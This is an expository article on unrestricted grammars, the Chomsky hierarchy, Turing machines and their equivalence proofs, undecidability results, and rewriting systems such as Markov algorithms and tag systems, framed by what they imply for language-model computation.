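# Unrestricted Grammars, Pattern Matching and Turing Machines: What They Imply about What Language Models Can Compute

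## Grammars, machines and language models: the basic ideas

An unrestricted grammar, also called a type-0 grammar, is a finite list of rules for changing strings of symbols. Each rule has a pattern and a replacement, and applying it means finding the pattern somewhere in the current string and substituting the replacement. These grammars generate exactly the languages that Turing machines can recognize. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory and running time, so repeated matching and replacing can carry out any computation.

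That result is decades old, but language models, which are programs that continue a text by predicting it one piece at a time, have renewed interest in it. If repeated matching suffices for any computation, the common criticism that language models only match patterns does not by itself limit what they can compute. Unlike the mathematical model of a computer, however, a real language model has a fixed size, reads a bounded amount of text and makes mistakes. Understanding what the result implies for language models requires some vocabulary from the theory of formal languages and computation, and a rough picture of how a language model produces text.

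### Strings, languages and rewriting rules

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, and a string is a finite sequence of them. For example, abba is a string over the alphabet {a, b}. The empty string, written ε, has no symbols. A formal language is any finite or infinite set of strings over an alphabet. The strings need not mean anything, so the set of all strings of a's whose length is prime is a language, as is the set of English sentences. The linguist Noam Chomsky used "language" in this sense in *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956) and defined a grammar as a device that produces all the strings of a language and no others. He also noted that most languages have no grammar of any kind, because every grammar must be finite and so there are only countably many grammars, while there are uncountably many languages.

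*The Chomsky Hierarchy* (Hunter, 2020) gives the standard definitions for grammars that work by rewriting strings. A grammar has terminal symbols, which may appear in finished strings, and nonterminal symbols, which are used in intermediate steps and must be removed by the end. One nonterminal, usually S, is the start symbol. A rewriting rule α → β allows α to be replaced with β wherever α occurs in a string; α must contain at least one symbol, but β may be empty. A derivation is a sequence of strings that begins with the start symbol, where each later string comes from applying one rule once to the string before it. The grammar generates a string if the string contains only terminals and some derivation ends in it.

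Hunter takes an example from a standard textbook. The following nine rules generate the strings of a's whose length is 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on:

- S → LFaR
- Fa → aaF
- FR → BR
- aB → Ba
- LB → LF
- LB → LX
- LX → X
- Xa → aX
- XR → ε

The symbols L and R mark the ends of the string. F travels to the right and doubles every a that it passes; at the right edge it turns into B, which travels back. Once B reaches the left edge there is a choice: it can become F and start another round of doubling, or become X, which moves through the string once more and removes the markers. The derivation of aa takes ten steps:

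S ⇒ LFaR ⇒ LaaFR ⇒ LaaBR ⇒ LaBaR ⇒ LBaaR ⇒ LXaaR ⇒ XaaR ⇒ aXaR ⇒ aaXR ⇒ aa

The grammar allows B to become either F or X. A grammar only defines which strings can be reached. Unlike a computer program, it has no input and no single next step.

### The Chomsky hierarchy

The rules above may have any form. Chomsky's *On certain formal properties of grammars* (1959) studies the effect of restricting their form step by step, which gives a hierarchy of four types of grammar. In the table, A and B stand for single nonterminals, x for a terminal, φ and ψ for any strings (including ε), and ω for any string except ε.

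| Type | Form of every rule | Languages | Matching machine | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A → x or A → xB | regular | finite automaton | some a's, then some b's |
| 2 | A → ω | context-free | pushdown automaton | n a's, then n b's |
| 1 | φAψ → φωψ | context-sensitive | linear bounded automaton | n a's, n b's, then n c's |
| 0 | α → β, with α not empty | recursively enumerable | Turing machine | encodings of Turing machines that halt from a blank tape |

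The rules S → aS, S → aB, B → bB and B → b generate the type-3 example. At every step but the last, the string has one nonterminal, at its right end. This symbol acts as a state in a finite automaton, a device that reads a string from left to right and has a fixed number of states and no other storage. Hunter explains that such a device cannot check that the a's and b's are equal in number, because it would need to distinguish every possible count of a's. With finitely many states, two different counts, say 73 and 94, must lead to the same state, so an automaton that accepts 73 a's followed by 73 b's will also accept 94 a's followed by 73 b's.

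A context-free grammar can generate n a's followed by n b's with two rules, S → aSb and S → ab, because the string grows from the middle and each step adds one a and one b. The corresponding machine is a finite automaton with a stack, a store that returns the most recent item first. It puts one item on the stack for each a and removes one for each b. Because a stack returns items in reverse order, the machine can recognize mirror images such as abba but cannot check in general that the second half of a string copies the first, as in abab. It also cannot recognize n a's followed by n b's and n c's, because matching the b's to the a's empties the stack and leaves no record of n for the c's.

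Type-1 rules replace one nonterminal at a time, but may require particular neighbours. The rules S → aSBC and S → aBC produce the right number of each letter but can leave them in the wrong order, as in aaBCBC. Swapping the letters directly with CB → BC would break the restriction because it replaces two symbols at once. The rules CB → CZ, CZ → WZ, WZ → WC and WC → BC are permitted and together have the same effect. They turn aaBCBC into aaBBCC, which the rules aB → ab, bB → bb, bC → bc and cC → cc then turn into aabbcc. Since the replacement ω is never empty, no step makes a string shorter. Testing whether the grammar generates a string of length n therefore never requires looking at longer strings, so it can be done by a linear bounded automaton, which is a Turing machine whose tape length is at most a constant multiple of its input length.

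A type-0 grammar can erase symbols, so the strings in the middle of a derivation may be enormously longer than the final string, and no general method can compute in advance how much longer. A grammar and its language can have different types. The doubling grammar above is type 0 because of rules such as aB → Ba, but Hunter points out that some type-1 grammar generates the same strings. Still, each step up the hierarchy adds languages that no grammar of the step below can generate.

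These differences all depend on sets of strings with no maximum length. Chomsky remarked in 1956 that if English sentences had a maximum length, a list of them would be a finite-state grammar, though one too complex to be of much use. Any finite set of strings has a finite-state grammar for the same reason, which matters for every physical device.

Linguists generally place human languages a little above the context-free level. English can nest pairs such as "if" and "then" inside one another without limit, which puts it beyond finite automata, and Swiss German has crossing dependencies that seem to put it beyond context-free grammars too. The full context-sensitive class looks far too large, since it includes sets that don't resemble human languages, such as the strings of prime length. Much work has gone into "mildly context-sensitive" grammars, which lie between the two classes.

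### Turing machines

Alan Turing described the Turing machine in 1936. It has a tape, which is an endless row of squares that each hold one symbol, and a head that scans one square at a time. It is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step, a transition table determines which symbol to write, which way to move by one square, and which state to enter next, based only on the current state and the scanned symbol. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* illustrates this with a machine that adds two numbers. On its tape, n + 1 ones represent the number n, and a 0, which is also the blank symbol, separates the two numbers.

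| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| q1 | (no entry) | write 0, move right, go to q2 |
| q2 | write 1, move right, go to q3 | write 1, move right, stay in q2 |
| q3 | write 0, move right, go to q4 | write 1, move left, stay in q3 |
| q4 | (no entry) | write 0, move right, halt |

To add 1 and 1, the machine starts on the leftmost 1 of 11011. It erases that 1, moves right to the gap and fills it. It then returns to the left end and erases another 1. After eight steps the tape holds 111, which stands for 2.

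We can record any moment of this computation as a single string by writing the state just before the symbol under the head. The computation starts as q1 11011, and one step later the string is 0 q2 1011. Only the part of the string around the state has changed. Each step of a Turing machine therefore replaces a small part of a string, and the equivalence of type-0 grammars and Turing machines rests on this fact.

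The endless tape and unlimited time are idealizations that keep the definition from excluding a function just because a particular machine is too small or too slow. As a result, a function may count as computable even if computing it would take more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

### Recognizing and deciding

A Turing machine recognizes a language if it halts and accepts every string in the language and accepts no others. On a string outside the language, it may halt and reject, or it may run forever. A machine decides a language if it also halts on every string. The difference matters to anyone waiting for an answer, because a recognizer that has been running for a year may be about to accept or may never stop. A language that some machine recognizes is called recursively enumerable.

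The standard example of a language that machines can recognize but not decide is the set of pairs of a machine M and an input w such that M halts on w. A recognizer runs M on w and accepts if M halts. Suppose a machine H could decide this language. Then one could build a machine D that takes a description of any machine M and uses H to find out whether M halts on its own description. D loops if M would halt, and halts if M would loop. Given its own description, D would halt exactly if it did not halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. The type-0 example in the table is also undecidable, because for every M and w one can build a machine that starts from a blank tape, writes w on it and then runs M, and which halts exactly if M halts on w.

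If one machine recognizes a language and another recognizes its complement, running them side by side until one accepts decides the language. The set of machines that halt is recognizable but undecidable, so no machine recognizes the set of machines that run forever, and no grammar generates it. For a type-0 grammar, a search through all derivations will find a given string if the grammar generates it, but no general method can tell when to stop searching.

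### The universal machine and the Church-Turing thesis

The adding machine can only add, but Turing also designed a universal machine, which can imitate any Turing machine whose description is on its tape. The description is an ordinary string, in which Turing wrote the state qᵢ as the letter D followed by i copies of A, and the symbol numbered j as D followed by j copies of C. One region of the tape holds the transition table of the machine to imitate, and another records that machine's configurations so far. In each cycle, the universal machine compares the latest state and scanned symbol with the entries of the table until it finds a match, then writes the next configuration to the right of the last one. It only compares, marks, copies and erases strings. A system is Turing-complete, or universal, if it can also carry out any computation that some Turing machine can, given unlimited memory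 and time.

Turing machines are the standard measure of what can be computed because of the Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church put forward independently in 1936. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) states it in terms of effective methods. A method is effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, reaches its result in finitely many steps, needs no equipment beyond paper and pencil, and requires no insight or ingenuity. The thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. Nobody can prove this as a theorem, because "effective" is an informal notion. The main evidence is that very different attempts to make the notion exact have all arrived at the same class of functions. An older version of the entry lists several of these attempts, including register machines and two systems that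 rewrite strings.

The Church–Turing thesis is narrower than many uses of it suggest. It concerns which functions a person could compute by rote, whatever the method and however long it takes. It does not imply that a particular device, such as a language model, computes all of them.

### From Thue to Chomsky

String rewriting is older than the Turing machine. In 1914 the Norwegian mathematician Axel Thue wanted a general method for deciding, given a finite list of pairs of strings, whether one can turn a string P into a string Q by repeatedly exchanging a substring for its partner. Power (2013) recounts in *Thue's 1914 paper* that Thue solved only special cases. For instance, if the two strings in every pair have the same length, only finitely many strings can be reached from P, so one can check them all. In 1947 the American logician Emil Post proved that no general method exists by showing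 that rules of the form "replace g by h" can simulate a Turing machine.

Post had by then been working on rewriting for more than twenty-five years. *The prehistory of generative grammar and Chomsky's debt to Emil Post* traces these "production systems" to an attempt, around 1920, to treat logical inference as pure manipulation of symbols. Illness and rejections delayed the full account until 1943. Its main theorem is striking: given some extra bookkeeping symbols, every such system reduces to rules that only delete a fixed string at the front and add a fixed string at the end. Post had found in 1921 how hard even tiny systems of this kind can be. One of them has two rules. If the string begins with 0, delete the first three symbols and add 00 at the end; if it begins with 1, delete the first three and add 1101. Post could find no way to predict which starting strings would eventually vanish.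 (Lag systems, close relatives that delete one symbol per step, resemble the way a language model extends its text.)

Chomsky introduced rules of the form "rewrite X as Y" to linguistics in 1956 and published his hierarchy of grammars in 1959. A footnote in the 1959 paper credits Post for the technical use of "generate". But *The prehistory of generative grammar* suggests that no linguist in the twentieth century cited the 1943 and 1947 papers in which Post set out rewriting systems and proved what they could do.

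### Transformer language models

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The input is a sequence of tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character, and the model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. This matters for tests on formal languages because the model may receive a run of eight a's as one or two tokens rather than as eight separate letters.

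The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also carries information about the token's position, and passes the vectors through a fixed stack of layers. The central operation in each layer is attention. From the vector at each position i the layer computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, which are again lists of numbers. It compares the query at i with the keys at position i and at all earlier positions, and turns the results into weights:

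w(i, j) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ / √d), with j ≤ i and the sum over all l ≤ i

Here d is the number of entries in each key vector. The output at i is the sum of the values vⱼ, each multiplied by its weight w(i, j). Attention therefore works like a lookup table that returns a mixture of all the values, weighted by how well their keys match the query, instead of the one value whose key matches. If one key matches far better than all the others, its weight comes close to 1 and attention behaves almost like an exact lookup over the earlier text. The other weights never reach exactly zero, so a very long text can blur the result. After attention, a small network transforms the vector at each position separately before the next layer begins.

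The model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In autoregressive decoding, a decoding rule picks one token, the system adds it to the end of the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same text always leads to the same continuation. Chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities instead, so the same question can produce different answers.

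A language model computes each new token with one pass through the same number of layers, however hard the question. It can do more computation on a problem by writing more tokens before its answer. These intermediate tokens, called the chain of thought, act as working memory because the model can use attention to look up anything in them. They closely resemble the record that Turing's universal machine keeps on its tape. A model that simulated the adding machine could write q1 11011, then 0 q2 1011, and so on, without needing to change any token it had already written.

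Two limits, precision and the context window, separate such a model from a machine with an endless tape. Precision is the number of bits the model uses for each internal number, often 16 or fewer, and rounding erases any difference too small for those bits. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can read at once. When the text outgrows the window, another part of the system, the context manager, selects which tokens the model reads at each step. The simplest context manager keeps only the most recent tokens. More elaborate ones replace old text with a summary or save it in files that the model can read later.

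## The proof that unrestricted grammars and Turing machines are equivalent

The proof consists of two constructions. One turns any unrestricted grammar into a Turing machine that recognizes the strings the grammar generates, and the other turns any Turing machine into a grammar that generates the strings the machine accepts. Both are simple enough to carry out by hand on small examples.

### A grammar at work

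Adhar, in *Building Grammer for a given Languages*, gives these eight rules for the strings of a's whose length is 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on:

1. S → ACaB
2. Ca → aaC
3. CB → DB
4. CB → E
5. aD → Da
6. AD → AC
7. aE → Ea
8. AE → ε

This grammar generates the same language as the nine-rule doubling grammar in the previous section, and A, B, C and D have the same roles as L, R, F and B there. The clean-up, however, now starts at the right end. When C meets B, either rule 3 turns C into D for another round of doubling, or rule 4 replaces both C and B with E. E then moves left to A, and both are erased.

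The derivation of aa takes six steps:

| Step | String | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ACaB | 1 |
| 2 | AaaCB | 2 |
| 3 | AaaE | 4 |
| 4 | AaEa | 7 |
| 5 | AEaa | 7 |
| 6 | aa | 8 |

The derivation of aaaa starts the same way but uses rule 3 at the third step, which adds a round of doubling:

| Step | String | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ACaB | 1 |
| 2 | AaaCB | 2 |
| 3 | AaaDB | 3 |
| 4 | AaDaB | 5 |
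| 5 | ADaaB | 5 |
| 6 | ACaaB | 6 |
| 7 | AaaCaB | 2 |
| 8 | AaaaaCB | 2 |
| 9 | AaaaaE | 4 |
| 10 | AaaaEa | 7 |
| 11 | AaaEaa | 7 |
| 12 | AaEaaa | 7 |
| 13 | AEaaaa | 7 |
| 14 | aaaa | 8 |

The grammar generates nothing else. After rule 1, every string before the final one contains exactly one letter from C, D and E, and each of the remaining rules needs one of these letters on its left side. So the string can change in only one place at a time, and the only choice is between rules 3 and 4 when C reaches B. After k rounds, the string at that point is A, then 2ᵏ a's, then CB. Rule 3 starts round k + 1, and rule 4 leads to the final string of 2ᵏ a's.

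Five of the eight rules (2, 4, 5, 7 and 8) lack the form that type 1 requires, so this is a type-0 grammar. Its language is nevertheless type 1, as the previous section mentioned. To see why, fuse each marker with an a next to it, so that a group such as [aCB] counts as one symbol. The derivation of aa then becomes

S ⇒ [ACaB] ⇒ [Aa][aCB] ⇒ [Aa][aE] ⇒ [Aa][Ea] ⇒ [AEa]a ⇒ aa

These strings match the six lines of the first table one for one, but none is shorter than the one before it. As Hunter notes, a grammar whose rules never shorten the string generates a type-1 language, even if its rules are not in the exact type-1 form.

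### From a grammar to a machine

Given a type-0 grammar G, we want a Turing machine that accepts exactly the strings G generates. The easiest machine to describe is nondeterministic, which means that its transition table may list several possible actions for the same state and symbol. Such a machine accepts an input if at least one sequence of choices leads to acceptance. The design in UT Austin's *Grammars and Turing Machines*, a set of lecture notes, uses two tapes. Tape 1 holds the input w and never changes. Tape 2 holds the current string of a derivation. The machine works as follows:

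1. Write S on tape 2.
2. Choose whether to continue the derivation (step 3) or to finish (step 4).
3. Choose a rule α → β and a position on tape 2. If α does not begin at that position, stop without accepting. Otherwise replace α with β, shift the rest of the tape if the two have different lengths, and return to step 2.
4. Compare the two tapes. Accept if they are identical, and stop without accepting if they are not.

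If G generates w, then some derivation leads from S to w in finitely many steps, and the machine accepts when its choices follow that derivation. Conversely, tape 2 holds only strings that the rules can produce from S, so the machine can accept w only if G generates it.

An ordinary Turing machine has one tape and makes no choices, so two conversions remain. The course notes *CMSC 28000 — Lecture 25* describe how one tape can simulate several. The single-tape machine stores the contents of the tapes side by side with a separator between them, marks the position of each head, and shifts the contents over when one region needs more room.

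To remove the choices, a deterministic machine tries every derivation of one step, then every derivation of two steps, and so on. Each level is finite because a grammar with r rules offers at most r·m ways to change a string of m symbols. The order matters because a machine that followed a single line of choices, always preferring rule 3 to rule 4, would go on doubling forever and never accept even aa.

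When the input is aaa, the level-by-level search produces aa, then aaaa, then eight a's, and never stops. The machine recognizes the language but does not decide it, and the construction guarantees only recognition. Another machine can decide this particular language by repeatedly halving the number of a's and checking whether the number is ever odd before it reaches 1.

### From a machine to a grammar

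The other construction has to connect two formalisms that lecture slides from the University of San Francisco describe as working in different directions. A machine starts with w on its tape and ends in an accepting state, while a grammar starts with S and has to end with w. The machine may also overwrite w, so that none of the input remains when it accepts.

Leiden University's *Computability* (2025), a lecture course, solves both problems by having the grammar produce two copies of a possible input. The grammar simulates the machine on one copy and, if the machine accepts, deletes everything except the other copy. We can picture the copies as two tracks on the same tape, where the symbol [a,x] stands for a square with a on the first track and x on the second.

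An example is a machine that accepts strings with an even number of a's. It moves right and replaces each a with x, switching between the states e (even so far) and o (odd so far). The blank symbol is □.

| State | If the square holds a | If the square holds □ |
|---|---|---|
| e | write x, move right, go to o | go to f (accept) |
| o | write x, move right, go to e | (no entry) |

Here is the full grammar. The dot in [·,□] means that the first track is empty in that square because the square is beyond the end of the input.

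| Number | Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S → eT | put the machine in its start state |
| 2 | T → [a,a]T | add an a to both tracks |
| 3 | T → [·,□] | end the input with a blank square |
| 4 | e[a,a] → [a,x]o | transition from e on a |
| 5 | o[a,a] → [a,x]e | transition from o on a |
| 6 | e[·,□] → f[·,□] | transition from e on the blank |
| 7 | f[·,□] → f | delete the blank square |
| 8 | [a,x]f → fa | keep only the first track |
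| 9 | f → ε | delete the state |

The derivation of aa takes eleven steps:

| Step | String | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | eT | 1 |
| 2 | e[a,a]T | 2 |
| 3 | e[a,a][a,a]T | 2 |
| 4 | e[a,a][a,a][·,□] | 3 |
| 5 | [a,x]o[a,a][·,□] | 4 |
| 6 | [a,x][a,x]e[·,□] | 5 |
| 7 | [a,x][a,x]f[·,□] | 6 |
| 8 | [a,x][a,x]f | 7 |
| 9 | [a,x]fa | 8 |
| 10 | faa | 8 |
| 11 | aa | 9 |

Steps 1 to 4 write the input, steps 5 to 7 simulate the machine's three moves, and steps 8 to 11 clean up. At step 8 the second track holds only x's, so the grammar needs the first track to recover aa.

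For a single a, the derivation reaches [a,x]o[·,□] and then no rule applies, because the machine has no entry for state o on a blank. The string still contains nonterminals, so the grammar has not generated anything. Nonterminals also remain if rule 9 deletes f too early, because only f can turn the bracketed symbols into letters.

A few additions make the method work for every Turing machine:

- The grammar must be able to write any number of blank squares, on either side of the input, because the machine may need room to work. If a derivation writes too few, the simulated head reaches the end of the string and the derivation gets stuck, but another derivation writes enough.
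- A transition that moves right gives one rule for each possible entry on the first track, as in rules 4 and 5. A transition that moves left also involves the neighbouring square. If the machine in state q reads v, writes v′, moves left and enters state p, the rules are [t,u]q[s,v] → p[t,u][s,v′] for all possible s, t and u. With two input letters and four tape symbols, this makes 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 rules for one transition.
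- The machine may accept in the middle of the tape, so the clean-up has to spread both ways. The rules [s,u]f → fsf and f[s,u] → fsf do this, leaving a copy of f on each side of the recovered letter, and f → ε removes the copies. Where the first track is empty, the rules simply omit s.

This construction works for any machine M. If M accepts w, it does so in finitely many steps and visits finitely many squares, so some derivation writes w with enough blanks, simulates M until it accepts, and then removes everything except w. Conversely, if the grammar generates w, some rule must have introduced f, which happens only when the second track shows M accepting. The simulation rules never change the first track, so the string that M accepted is w.

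Das (2020) gives another proof, which needs no second track because it runs the machine backwards. He first modifies the machine to erase its whole tape before accepting, so that it has a single accepting configuration. The grammar starts from that configuration and applies every transition in reverse. For example, a move that changes ea into xo becomes the rule xo → ea. If the derivation reaches a starting configuration, the remaining rules remove the start state and the end markers, leaving only the input. Several configurations may lead to the same next one, so the backward derivation can be nondeterministic even if the machine is deterministic.

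In either version, the grammar applies one rule for each move of the machine, plus some extra steps to set up and clean up. Simulating a machine by rewriting therefore adds little overhead. Finding out whether a grammar generates a given string can take much more computation, because the search may have to go through exponentially many strings before it finds the right derivation.

We can also apply the construction to Turing's universal machine, which gives one fixed list of rules that generates exactly the strings consisting of a description of a machine M followed by an input that M accepts. The same list works for every M, because the description of M is part of the string.

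### Why rules that shorten the string matter

In the even-number grammar, only rules 7 and 9 make the string shorter. They remove a blank square and a state, which were useful in the computation but don't belong in the result. A grammar without such rules can't remove scratch work, so everything it writes ends up in the final string.

If no rule of G shortens the string, then no string in a derivation of w is longer than w, as the previous section explained. The two-tape machine can therefore stop as soon as tape 2 holds more symbols than tape 1, which makes it a nondeterministic linear bounded automaton. There are also only finitely many strings no longer than w, so a machine can list all those reachable from S and then stop. There may be many strings to consider. Ten symbols and an input of length 12 give a little over a trillion candidates. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026)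 explains that membership for type-1 grammars is decidable but PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input length.

In 1964 the linguist S.-Y. Kuroda proved the converse, that every language a nondeterministic linear bounded automaton accepts has a type-1 grammar (leaving aside the empty string). The construction is the two-track one, repacked so that the grammar never has to delete a symbol. The grammar needs no extra blank squares, since the automaton never leaves its input, and the state can share a symbol with the square under the head, as the markers did in the fused version of the doubling grammar. The result still holds if the tape is some constant number of times longer than the input, because a larger alphabet can pack several squares into one symbol.

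Type-0 grammars depend on deletion for their extra power over type-1 grammars. Suppose we add a new terminal symbol # to a type-0 grammar and pad the right side of every shortening rule with # until it is as long as the left side. In the doubling grammar, CB → E becomes CB → E#, and AE → ε becomes AE → ##. We also add rules that let # swap places with any neighbour, so that it never prevents a match. No rule of the new grammar shortens a string, so its language is type 1. The derivation of aa now ends in ##aa#, which has five symbols, the same length as AaaCB, the longest string in the original derivation.

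The same change works for any type-0 grammar. The original grammar generates w if and only if the new one generates w with some number of #'s mixed in. For any given number of #'s, an exhaustive search can determine whether the new grammar generates such a string. But if the search finds none, there may still be one with more #'s. Type-0 grammars are harder than type-1 grammars only because nothing limits the scratch space in advance. When a language model writes out its work, the length of the text corresponds to the amount of scratch space.

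### Deterministic and nondeterministic linear bounded automata

Nondeterminism adds no power to Turing machines with unlimited tape, because a deterministic machine can try all the choices one after another. That method needs space to keep track of the choices, and a linear bounded automaton may not have enough. Kuroda asked whether deterministic linear bounded automata recognize all the languages that nondeterministic ones do, and the question is still open.

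The best known general simulation comes from Walter Savitch, who showed in 1970 that a deterministic machine with about n² squares can simulate a nondeterministic machine that uses about n squares on an input of length n. To test whether one configuration can lead to another in at most 2ᵏ steps, his method tries each possible configuration as a midpoint and tests the two halves in the same way, with at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps each. The second half reuses the space of the first, so the machine only has to store a chain of about n midpoints, each about n symbols long.

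A proof that deterministic linear bounded automata are weaker than nondeterministic ones would also show that L ≠ NL, where L and NL are the classes of problems that deterministic and nondeterministic machines can solve with logarithmic memory. Choudhury, Gupta and Tewari still called the relation between L and NL "a big open question" in *Path Isolation and Reachability in Surface-Embedded Graphs* (November 2026). *Resolution of the Linear-Bounded Automata Question* (2021) announced a proof that the deterministic automata are weaker, but complexity theorists have not accepted it as settling the matter. Nor has anyone shown that the two kinds of automata are equally powerful. In *Nondeterministic Space and Time from Backward Feedback* (2026), Farhat and Didehvar could show only that one of their classes lies between deterministic and nondeterministic space, including in the linear case. If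 deterministic and nondeterministic space were known to be equal, the class would be known to equal both.

Two results from autumn 2026 come close to the question. In October OpenAI released a proof that random bits add nothing to the power of machines with logarithmic memory, one of hundreds of results that *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) described the day after their release. OpenAI soon added a version in the proof-checking language Lean, according to *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026). In November *NL = UL* (Hoza, 2026) proved that any nondeterministic machine with logarithmic memory can be replaced by an unambiguous one, which has at most one accepting sequence of choices for each input.

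A standard padding argument extends Hoza's result to linear bounded automata. If we add dummy symbols to the input until it is exponentially longer, memory that is logarithmic in the new length is linear in the original length. So every nondeterministic linear bounded automaton has an equivalent one with at most one accepting computation on each input. But nobody knows how a deterministic machine could find that computation in linear space.

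Kuroda's other question, whether the complement of every type-1 language is also type 1, has been answered. *we all guessed wrong* (2009) recounts that most researchers expected the answer to be no, because it seemed impossible for a nondeterministic machine with so little space to check that no sequence of choices accepts. In 1987 Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi independently proved that such a machine can do this, so the answer is yes. Their machine first counts the configurations reachable from the start. It then guesses that many different configurations, verifies that each is reachable, and checks that none of them accepts. Because the count is exact, the machine cannot have missed a reachable configuration.

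### What no algorithm can decide

The previous section showed that no machine can decide whether a given Turing machine halts on a given input. The construction from machines to grammars implies that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary type-0 grammar G generates a given string w. Suppose such an algorithm existed. To find out whether a machine M halts on w, we could change M so that it accepts whenever it halts, convert it into a grammar, and run the algorithm on that grammar and w. This would solve the halting problem, contradicting the earlier result.

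The grammar built from the universal machine generates a description of M followed by w exactly when M accepts w, so no algorithm can decide which strings even this one grammar generates. It follows that no computable function of the length of w bounds the scratch space that a derivation of w needs, as the previous section stated without proof. If one did, a machine could decide whether the grammar generates w by computing the bound, listing all the strings up to that length that are reachable from S, and checking whether w is among them.

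Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result from membership to almost every other question about the language. A property of languages is non-trivial if some but not all recursively enumerable languages have it. For any non-trivial property, no algorithm can determine, for every type-0 grammar, whether its language has that property.

The proof again uses the halting problem. Let P be the property, and suppose that the empty language lacks it. (If the empty language has P, use the property of lacking P instead, since an algorithm for either one answers both.) Choose some language K that has P. Given a machine M and an input w, build a new machine N that works as follows. On any input x, N first ignores x and runs M on w. If M halts, N then runs a recognizer for K on x and accepts if the recognizer does. There are two cases:

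- If M halts on w, then N accepts exactly the strings in K, and its language has P.
- If M runs forever on w, then N never gets as far as x and accepts nothing, so its language lacks P.

We then convert N into a grammar. An algorithm that could decide whether the grammar's language has P could also decide whether M halts on w. The argument only requires us to write N down, not to run it.

So no algorithm can determine in general whether a type-0 grammar generates any string, whether it generates only finitely many, whether it generates aa, or whether two such grammars generate the same language. Having a type-1 grammar is also a non-trivial property of languages. So although a grammar's rules show its type, no algorithm can determine in general whether a grammar of a more restricted type generates the same language.

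Rice's theorem applies only to properties of the language. Questions about the rules are often easy, such as whether any rule shortens the string or whether the grammar generates aa within a thousand steps. The theorem also doesn't rule out answers for particular grammars. We could prove exactly what the doubling grammar generates because somebody designed it to be easy to follow. Fortnow makes the same point about software in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), noting that despite Rice's theorem, people have generally known how well-designed programs work, or at least how they should work.

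Restricting the workspace makes some of these questions decidable. A linear bounded automaton with s states and k tape symbols, running on n squares, has at most s·n·kⁿ configurations. If a deterministic one runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a configuration and will never halt. With five states, three symbols and twenty squares, the limit is about 350 billion steps. Both halting and membership are therefore decidable for these machines, as John (2011) explains in *Linear Bounded Automata*.

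It is undecidable whether a linear bounded automaton accepts any string. For any Turing machine M and input w, we can build one that accepts a string exactly when the string is a complete record of M halting on w, with every configuration written out in order. The automaton needs no space beyond the record itself, because it only has to compare each configuration with the next. It accepts some string exactly when M halts on w, so an algorithm that could decide whether such automata accept any string would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

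## Language-model decoding as a rewriting system

A type-0 grammar can match a pattern anywhere in a string, and often more than one rule can apply next. A language model with greedy decoding has neither freedom, because the text determines the next token and new tokens go only at the end. Several older rewriting systems are just as restricted, yet they can simulate every Turing machine. One of them, the Lag system, closely describes how a language model generates text.

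### How little matching is enough

The Soviet mathematician Andrey Markov Jr. removed the choice by putting the rules in order. At each step, a Markov algorithm takes the first rule on its list whose pattern occurs in the string and applies it to the leftmost occurrence. It stops when no pattern occurs, or after a rule marked as final. These three rules turn a binary number into a row of strokes:

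1. |0 → 0||
2. 1 → 0|
3. 0 → ε

Starting from 101, which is 5 in binary, the algorithm takes eight steps:

101 ⇒ 0|01 ⇒ 00||1 ⇒ 00||0| ⇒ 00|0||| ⇒ 000||||| ⇒ 00||||| ⇒ 0||||| ⇒ |||||

Rule 1 moves a stroke to the right past a 0 and doubles it, because a binary digit is worth twice as much as the same digit one place to its right. The order of the rules is part of the program. If rule 3 came first, it would delete the 0 in 101 immediately, and the result would be two strokes instead of five.

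A list like this can run any deterministic Turing machine. As in the grammars built from machines in the previous section, each transition becomes one or more rules that change the string next to the state. The string contains only one state, so at most one of these rules fits at each step. A few more rules add blank squares when the head reaches an end of the string. Ordered find-and-replace is therefore universal, and programmers have often built it into software without intending to build a computer. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, an online catalogue of accidentally Turing-complete systems, lists search-and-replace functions among the warning signs.

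A Post tag system looks only at the first symbol of the string, without searching the rest. It deletes a fixed number of symbols from the front and adds a string at the end that depends on that first symbol. One example is the two-rule system that Post could not solve in 1921. According to Wolfram, in *History [of tag systems]*, every starting string of up to 28 symbols eventually leads that system into a repeating cycle, but the behaviour along the way varies greatly with the starting string.

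A tag system that deletes two symbols per step can do arithmetic. Take the rules a → bc, b → a and c → aaa, and let a row of n a's stand for the number n. From 3, the system goes to 5:

aaa ⇒ abc ⇒ cbc ⇒ caaa ⇒ aaaaa

In general it replaces an even n with n/2 and an odd n with (3n + 1)/2. It first deletes the a's in pairs and writes bc for each pair. If n is odd, it deletes the last a together with the first b, so it then reads the c's instead of the b's and writes three a's each time instead of one. Deleting symbols without reading them thus lets the system test whether n is even. Whether every starting number eventually leads to 1 is the Collatz problem, which has gone unsolved for decades.

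Minsky (1961), in *Recursive Unsolvability of Post's Problem of "Tag"*, proved that a tag system can represent any Turing machine. He encoded the tape's contents and the head's position as one number, so that every instruction of the machine multiplied or divided that number by 2, 3, 5 or 7. The tag system stores the number as the length of a row of identical symbols. His first version deleted 210 symbols (2 × 3 × 5 × 7) per step, which he then reduced to six. Cocke and Minsky, in *Universality of TAG Systems with P-2*, reduced it to two. This encoding is very inefficient, since a tape with forty used squares may need a row of a trillion symbols, but later constructions made the simulation much faster.

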